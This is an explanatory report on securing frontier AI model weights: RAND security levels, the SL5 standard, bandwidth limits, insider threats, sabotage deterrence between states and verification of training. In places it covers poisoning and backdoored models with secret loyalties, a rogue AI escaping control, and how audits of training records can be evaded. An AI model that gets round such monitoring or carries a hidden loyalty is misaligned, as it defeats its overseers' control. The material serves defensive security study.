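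Security can stop an attacker who underestimates it, but it can deter only attackers who know about it beforehand. A lab therefore has some reason to publish how well protected its models are while keeping the details secret.

### RAND's five levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are familiar, such as tricking staff out of their passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, having a spy apply for a job, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing the building by force. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods were probably feasible only for the top two grades, so a company that worries mainly about criminals may not have prepared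 for them.

Each security level corresponds to one grade of attacker and includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside testing of defences |
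| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

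Layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If the chance of getting through each one is 50 percent, the chance of getting through two is 25 percent, through four about 6 percent, and through eight about 0.4 percent. These figures assume the layers are independent, which they are not if an attacker can switch off all eight from one administrator's account.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent guards and software could still lose its weights if somebody left a second copy on a poorly protected server.

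The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed but untested guesses. RAND also suspects that public evidence understates the threat, because many national security experts said most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

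In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

### A standard for level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI lab staff, government security specialists and data-centre companies, is trying to make that level achievable. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and adapts 43 controls, mostly from a US government catalogue of security measures. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants a lab to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. But in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group expects that, without a change of course, labs will automate AI research before any of them reaches SL5.

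The draft assumes an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spending several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only the defences that take longest to prepare:

- Buildings need radio shielding, interlocking double doors and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows, much like the rooms where the US government handles secret intelligence.
- Chips need security features that designers must include before manufacturing begins, so labs have to negotiate with chipmakers years ahead.
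- Staff need vetting, and it takes time to build an organisation that can do it.
- Suppliers need continuous checks, as do their own suppliers.

Under this plan, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the models' weights and run only code that the lab had tested and signed. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it.

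This design suits an unreleased model better than a commercial product, because customers could not connect to the network. The draft's main example is a lab close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access. A lab that put a copy of the model on ordinary commercial servers would give thieves an easier target.

### Where the leading labs stand

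On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to government-backed hackers. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments put both companies at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level.

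*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterised the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, since outsiders can miss defences as well as weaknesses. More importantly, by Faisal's account, Anthropic had conceded in its own risk report in August that sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters, which could not confirm the Financial Times report.

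Anthropic has nevertheless adopted some of the measures RAND recommends. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes further work that began in April 2026. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

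The labs are also preparing for human spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor its own staff.

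Attackers much weaker than a state can break into a lab's systems. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that security researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model. Breaking in is only one step towards stealing a model's weights, but three people with a commercial AI model are far weaker than the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

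In the other incident, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out, but it learned of the route from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring.

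### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

One way to protect weights is to limit how fast data can leave the place where they are stored. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Sending a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

Compression shortens this considerably, because the method described earlier would shrink the file to about 144 gigabytes. That method might damage a frontier model more than it damaged the small one in the experiment, but a cautious lab would plan for attackers to use it.

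| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 terabyte) | Compressed file (144 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 32 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 133 days |

The lab would need a limit of about 0.14 megabits a second to make stealing the compressed file take 93 days. A thief might also take longer than the table suggests. One who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit connection, to avoid crowding out normal traffic, would need 133 days for the compressed file.

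The delay gives the lab more chances to notice the transfer. Suppose its staff have a 5 percent chance of spotting it on any given day. If the thief needs 93 days, the staff will almost certainly catch it. If compression cuts the time to 13 days, their chance of catching it falls to about 49 percent, and at 100 megabits a second it is below 1 percent. So even a strict limit works much better when somebody is watching the traffic.

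Delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. If freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a few months, a thief who waits 93 days will lose much of the advantage. The lab could keep changing the weights too, so pieces copied in different weeks no longer fit together.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the bandwidth limit, because an intruder who takes over a computer can change a limit set in software. They leave the exact figure open, but a strict limit would get in the way of ordinary work. A token of text takes up roughly 32 bits, so a 1-megabit-per-second connection carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for only about 300 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of the text were the model's private reasoning, the lab could discard that before sending the rest, and the connection would serve about 3,000 agents. The lab could also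 run more of the work inside the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some calling them an incredibly useful tool and others calling them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive. The draft even creates a legitimate reason to carry weights on drives, since an enclave has to use encrypted physical media to send anything too large for its connection.

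### Keeping weights secret while a model runs

Encrypting a stored file protects it from anyone without the key. To run the model, however, the chip needs the actual numbers, and an intruder who controls the computer around the chip may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and it records what it has loaded.
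2. It signs the record with a secret key fixed in the hardware. This is a form of attestation.
3. The lab's key server checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and running approved software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the surrounding computer cannot read, and encrypts any data again before sending it out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next major step in protecting weights, though the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Nearly two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, not the AI chip itself. Commercial designs are also not meant to resist someone who physically attacks the hardware, as a state with access to a data centre might.

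Individually harmless operations can also add up to a theft. For example, if one approved operation selects part of the weights and another copies numbers to an output, an intruder could combine them to copy out the model a piece at a time. The lab could allow operations only in approved sequences, or package them into larger blocks that it has checked. But neither would stop an authorised employee from approving a malicious program.

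### What the levels leave out

RAND designed its levels around theft, so a high level does not show that a model is free of tampering. The study explicitly leaves out integrity and does not include data poisoning among its 38 attack methods. A lab could reach SL4 and still train on poisoned text. Several measures, such as requiring two people to approve a change, help against both theft and tampering, and signed checkpoints can expose a swapped model. But limits on outgoing data do not stop poisoned text from coming in. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment described earlier would probably fill only a megabyte or two.

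The SL5 draft goes further by making integrity one of its goals. A lab would hold all outside data in a separate area until automated screening cleared it, and people would review at least a sample of anything flagged. The lab would also record which version of the screening software had checked each item, so that it could tell which data to scan again if a better detector came along. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. A lab that met the whole standard would be much better protected against theft than against poisoning.

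Reporting rules could treat weight theft and tampering more evenly than security levels do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that malicious modification of weights count as a critical safety incident, just as theft does.

Know-how is also hard to protect. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. A model's design takes up far less space, and many more people need to know it. A 10-megabyte design document would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, and an engineer who changes jobs may remember the important parts. Stolen know-how takes longer to exploit, since the thief still needs data, chips and time to train a model. But it can help with many later models, while stolen weights soon become outdated. A rival that finds the weights too well guarded may try to recruit the engineers instead.

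### The cost to research

The strictest measures would slow a lab's own researchers. In a weight enclave, nobody could write and run code interactively, because the lab would first have to test and sign every program. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since the enclaves could not connect to one another directly. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

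Anthropic's recent work gives some idea of how much improving security disrupts a lab. In 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Improving existing systems caused a few months of disruption, whereas SL5 would require new buildings and permanent changes to how staff work.

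Whether stronger security is worth the delay depends on how likely theft is. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its closest rival, and security slows its research by 10 percent. Over a year, the lab loses 1.2 months of progress. If theft would erase the six-month lead, the security is worth the delay only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points.

A company may reasonably reject this trade-off even when its government disagrees, because the company suffers the delay while much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser quoted by Mehta, thinks the government should require labs to do much more. Rosen wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and expert help. This would help because a company cannot easily find out on its own which foreign services are targeting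 it.

### Punishing insiders

Employees are easier to punish than foreign spies because a lab knows who they are and a court can usually reach them. Under the main US law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to 15 years in prison if the thief knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and up to ten years if it is for the economic benefit of another person or company.

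The best-known AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. From May 2022, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he pasted it into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he became an executive at one Chinese start-up and founded another. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

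The case shows that an insider can face a long prison sentence, but also that a lab may take a long time to notice the theft. Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and only then discovered the earlier ones, which had begun about 19 months before. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before. If he had left a few days earlier, the United States would probably never have put him on trial. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down, because he took know-how rather than weights.

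The law fits sabotage less well. The act covers altering or destroying a trade secret as well as copying it, so it could apply to an employee who corrupts a model for a foreign government. If no foreign government stands to benefit, prosecutors have to prove that the employee meant to benefit someone else economically, which would be difficult if the employee acted from a grudge.

Computer-misuse law is uncertain too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer entitled to open a model's weights might have the same defence after copying them for a rival.

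Another part of that law punishes intentional damage. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job included deleting files. Prosecutors could try similar reasoning against an engineer who poisons a model, though it is so far untested.

### Vetting and two-person rules

Because punishment comes late, labs also try to prevent insiders from tampering. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at every level would fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the lab would recheck them every 13 to 18 months. Staff in the most sensitive jobs would also have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on later employment.

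A company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it monitors them. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard. Anthropic expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, according to a securities filing that Constantin quotes.

Two-person rules help when vetting fails. Suppose 50 employees can open the weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 39 percent. If any theft takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 9 percent, and they would still have to find each other. With only 20 authorised employees, the chance that at least two are willing is less than 2 percent. However, a foreign service that has recruited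 one employee can look for a second.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a lab's weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was in the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. A restricted interface is a compromise that lets researchers work with the model without being able to copy its weights.

Senior managers are harder to control because they can grant themselves access or tell a subordinate to approve a request. Peter Williams was a general manager with full access to his company's secure network. He carried hacking tools out on a portable drive and sold them to the Russian broker that the United States sanctioned in February 2026. When the company learned of a leak, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. A judge later sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

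A lab can make such abuse harder by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that a manager's order alone cannot unlock the weights. The SL5 draft also requires one of the two to be a specially vetted custodian. But a chief executive who can dismiss the custodians can still pressure them or appoint more compliant ones. To prevent this, the board would have to protect the custodians' jobs and let the security team refuse orders. Senior leaders are also harder to prosecute, because both the Economic Espionage Act and computer-misuse law require the act to be unauthorised. A chief executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model could claim to have authorised the change on the company's behalf.

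## Would threats of mutual sabotage restrain tampering or encourage it?

Threats of mutual sabotage would probably cause more tampering with AI models than they prevent, although they might slow some of the riskiest projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive the retaliation. MAIM uses the threat of tampering as a deterrent. If a country tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project.

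### The ladder of sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state built it, other states would be at that state's mercy, or everyone would be in danger if the state lost control of it. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

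They believe that states can already disable such projects, so MAIM exists by default. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, staff phones and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Stealing the weights also belongs here.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
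4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

To keep mutual sabotage from escalating into war, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that rivals explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack. States would develop more ways to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, which would make missiles less necessary, and build data centres far from cities. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and avoid fortifying their own projects. They would also press each other to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers.

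### One ruined training run

Suppose Russia, which has a weak AI industry, fears that an American lab is about to automate its own research. Russian intelligence secretly corrupts the lab's training run, and the new model turns out badly. The effect of the sabotage depends on what the Americans think went wrong.

A lab whose training run fails may think the cause was an engineering fault. Suppose the lab initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that someone is sabotaging the run. Sabotage ruins 80 percent of the runs it targets, and ordinary faults ruin 20 percent of the others. After a failure, the chance that it was sabotage is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. The lab will probably blame its chips or its data, go back to a saved checkpoint and try again. If Russia sabotaged the run, it has gained some time, but the lab doesn't know that anyone wants it to stop.

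Hendrycks and colleagues see this kind of cover as an advantage, because a hidden attack causes little diplomatic trouble. But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which makes innocent faults look suspicious. If public threats raise the lab's initial estimate of the chance of sabotage to 50 percent, the same failure would raise it to 80 percent, even if Russia had done nothing.

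Alternatively, the lab finds the malware and the government blames the wrong country. Suppose Russia planted it, but officials consider China three times as likely a culprit, and the evidence fits both equally well. They will be 75 percent sure that China did it. They might impose sanctions on China or, if they see the attack as a national emergency, sabotage a Chinese training run. China knows it is innocent, so it will probably see this as an unprovoked attempt to hold it back, and may reply in kind. Talks with Beijing would not stop the Russian attacks. Russia would have slowed two competitors with one operation, which gives it a reason to do it again.

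Finally, Russia could claim the attack and threaten more unless the lab stops automating its research. The Americans would then know who attacked them and why, but the president would be facing public blackmail and would probably respond with sanctions or a cyberattack on Russia. The response could in principle be much worse. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) notes that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The claim would also prompt the lab's engineers to search for the intruders and shut them out. Russia could make its claim privately to reduce the pressure for revenge, but to be believed it might have to reveal details that would help the engineers.

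*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". This is correct for deterrence by denial, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it, whoever causes the failure. But the paper's escalation ladder does need attribution, because early acts of sabotage are meant to tell a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. An attack cannot send that message if the victim blames its own chips, and sends it badly if the victim blames another country.

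### Recognising a bid for dominance

A state has to recognise a dangerous project before sabotaging it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China can reliably identify such projects. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 because the company had built it so cheaply. Progress may also come in sudden jumps at any of a dozen or more labs, and governments may spread false information about how far they have got. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a race to build superintelligence.

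*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No comparable measurement reveals a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

The huge stakes make governments more likely to sabotage innocent projects by mistake. A government considering punishment has reason to wait for good evidence, because it might harm an innocent party. Under MAIM, waiting can be the bigger risk. If failing to stop a real bid for dominance would be nine times as harmful as sabotaging an innocent project, a government should act as soon as it is more than 10 percent sure. It would then attack some projects that were almost 90 percent likely to be harmless. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side tries to strike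 first because it expects the other to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Governments would spy on each other and misjudge what they saw even without MAIM. But MAIM would give them more tools for sabotage and a justification for using them, so a misjudgement would be more likely to end in an attack.

The DeepSeek surprise supports Arnold's view that outsiders can miss important progress. It is unknown whether they would miss a full intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections the recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and respond, but these projections may be wrong.

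### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

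Attacking the electricity supply may be less effective than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. It reports that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connections. A foreign saboteur would have options that the authorities lack, but data centres could also use their backup generators during a short cyberattack on the grid.

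Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is harder than attack. They argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also think the labs are easy to infiltrate, and outside ratings support this, placing OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

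*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues, however, that saboteurs who get in can delay AI development but not prevent it, since developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. It notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress at a slower pace. These exercises are weak evidence, because there were few of them and the players were guessing at the future. The opposing view has even less evidence, because MIRI observed that in early 2025 no state was visibly threatening or sabotaging a rival's AI progress beyond using export controls.

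Slowing both sides may even help the leader. Suppose the United States needs 12 more months to reach superintelligence and China needs 18. If sabotage cuts the speed of both by a third, the United States will need 18 months and China 27, so the American lead will grow from six months to nine. China would have to do more damage than it suffers just to keep the gap from widening.

### The missing conditions for deterrence

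MIRI also tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The target cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. Other states can monitor that line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are believably able to carry out their threat.
5. They are believably willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the gain.
7. The target takes costs and benefits into account.

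MIRI considers the lack of a workable red line the biggest problem. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw one at fully automated AI research. But labs can automate gradually, handing a little more work to AI each month, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. If a state waits until the automation is complete, it may have very little time left to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has blacked out the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words like "reasonable". The grid is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. A national blackout is also much easier to recognise than the point at which AI agents do most of a lab's research.

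Events since then fit MIRI's picture better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of AI improving itself have arguably begun, since coding agents now do so much engineering. Labs seem to be approaching full automation gradually, without crossing a threshold on any single day.

MAIM also has difficulty meeting the sixth condition. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by carrying on and being sabotaged, and carrying on offers some chance of success. If superintelligence is worth 100 times what the attempt costs, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time before the attempt stopped being worthwhile. Threatening other targets would increase the state's potential losses, but it would also move the dispute towards war.

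Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. That is plausible, but it is a smaller benefit than the stalemate *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities are easier to watch, but restricting them would also delay useful AI.

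### Sabotage as the normal state of affairs

Sabotage can spread without restraining anyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and China each get 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country gains a point by committing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 2 points instead of 3.

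The RAND paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to its basic game, and each makes the rivalry less stable. These results support Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that rivals will sabotage each other. They give less support to their hope of a standoff maintained by threats alone, because both sides sabotage each other even in the basic game.

It is uncertain whether this rivalry would lead to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also describe a danger specific to hidden attacks. A state that doesn't know its systems are compromised may enter a confrontation expecting to win, while the saboteur also expects to win because it knows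 about the compromise.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores a different way to avoid such a conflict. It uses a game in which the leading state tries to show that it would not abuse its advantage, and the rival sees this signal and decides whether to attack before the advantage arrives. This kind of reassurance is difficult because an aggressive state would also want to look peaceful.

### The conflict with secure labs

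MAIM works only if labs remain vulnerable to sabotage, so it conflicts with efforts to secure them. Many of the measures that stop thieves, such as isolated networks and two-person approval, also stop saboteurs.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept this conflict and want to limit security, protecting labs against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders but not against superpowers. They argue that keeping superpowers out could take years and would mean removing many of the Chinese researchers American labs depend on. It could also alarm rivals, who might see a heavily protected project as preparation for a bid for dominance.

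Better security could make rivals more dangerous in another way. Wildeford and Delaney note that China may be able to steal a leading American model, which would keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. If security prevents that theft, China has more reason to fear the American lead. And if security also prevents covert sabotage, rivals can stop a project only by attacking it openly.

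But a lab cannot leave itself open only to responsible governments that want to slow it down. The weakness that lets China degrade a training run may also let in criminals or a smaller state. An intruder who can make a model worse may be able to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty instead, and the lab might not be able to tell which the intruder had done. Tolerating sabotage would therefore also expose the lab to subversion, which could be much more harmful.

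Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because both sides could strike back after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects open to a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable, but that treaty left each country exposed to retaliation and did not require either side to leave its nuclear forces open to a first strike.

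Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM should not be judged by this standard. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is pre-emptive and does not rely on retaliation. They also intend MAIM to last only until states can build a system of verification. But the comparison with Iran is not very reassuring, because China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

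Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make such attacks less rewarding by hardening, hiding and dispersing their facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains overwhelming power. If he is wrong, a country could find its rival's project hidden and well defended when it most wants to stop that project.

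Nobody has tested either approach, but criminals and spies already threaten labs, so the case for protecting models from digital tampering does not depend on who is right about superintelligence. A partial compromise would be to secure the weights and training systems but leave the buildings vulnerable to missiles. States could still threaten a project they seriously feared, but to stop it they would have to attack another country openly, which they would be much less likely to do on a 10 percent suspicion.

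## Could rival states check that neither is tampering with the other's models?

Rival states could check some of what they tell each other about their AI models, but no inspection could prove that a government never ordered an attack. With enough access, an inspector could confirm that a developer trained a particular model as it claims. Confirming that a country isn't running a stolen model is much harder, because the inspector would need to know about every computer that could run one.

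The difference comes from how much evidence each activity leaves. Training takes thousands of chips and produces checkpoints, logs and data files for months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, estimated that training a model with a trillion weights would keep about 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a year. Running a copy takes far fewer chips, and ordering a theft may take only a conversation. At one byte per weight, a copy of that model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary servers could hold it.

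Verification appeals to people who want an alternative to threats of sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge the risk of war to be high if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI and low if they agree to restrict it. Both are MIRI researchers who favour such an agreement. They leave open how states could move from threats to an agreement, and suggest finding ways to make a promise of non-aggression credible.

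### Fixing the record before training

A developer can sign its own checkpoints to protect itself against intruders. A rival state needs more than that, because it has to worry that the developer will falsify the records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to make this difficult:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into a single number.
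2. That number determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. The inspector recomputes the number and checks that the starting weights and the order match it.

Changing one character of the data produces a completely different order. So a developer that trained on secret data can't easily find a harmless dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.

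The inspector must also check that the checkpoints are real. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. The inspector can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that the developer says came just before it. Invented checkpoints did not show the expected pattern. Testing 1 percent of the data this way would take about 1.3 percent as much computing as training.

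The test works only on data the inspector has, so it can't reveal text the developer added but never declared. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a small addition that plants a backdoor, or small direct changes to the weights.

Even a perfect record would not show that the data were clean, because text poisoned before the developer hashed it would pass every later check. But if someone discovered a backdoor, investigators could search the exact data the model was trained on.

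### Replaying parts of the training

To find undeclared data, the inspector can repeat some of the training and see whether the result is the same. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works when a customer pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. The company records every step and regularly saves a checkpoint containing everything needed to resume training. It then seals the records with hashes. The inspector waits until the records are sealed to choose steps at random, then reloads the checkpoint before each one and runs the training again.

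A developer that knew in advance which segments of a training run the inspector would replay could falsify the others. Suppose the developer has falsified 10 segments, and each segment independently has a 5 percent chance of being replayed. The chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the inspector has about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one. If the inspector instead replays exactly 10 segments out of 200, Xia and colleagues' formula gives a 40.85 percent chance.

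The table shows the chance of catching at least one falsified segment.

| Share of segments replayed | 1 falsified | 10 falsified | 100 falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well against a developer that cheats throughout training but poorly against one that cheats only once. Replay would be just as likely to expose an insider who added unrecorded data to training.

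Replaying a training run is convincing only if honest training gives the same result both times. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. An inspector could ignore small differences, but a cheat could then hide small changes among them. Several groups have tried to solve this problem.

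Xia and colleagues made training exactly repeatable on matching chips and software. They replayed 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every replayed step matched the original exactly. There were no false alarms in 15,000 simulated audits of honest training. The method slowed training by 13 to 50 percent for models with 7 billion weights, depending on the length of the text.

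The researchers also used the company's own records to pick suspicious-looking steps to check. This cut the time for an audit by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where the cheating changed how fast the model learned. When the cheating involved skipping steps, the audit took 38 percent longer than with purely random choices. The researchers used their knowledge of each type of cheating to decide how many steps to check, which a real inspector could not do.

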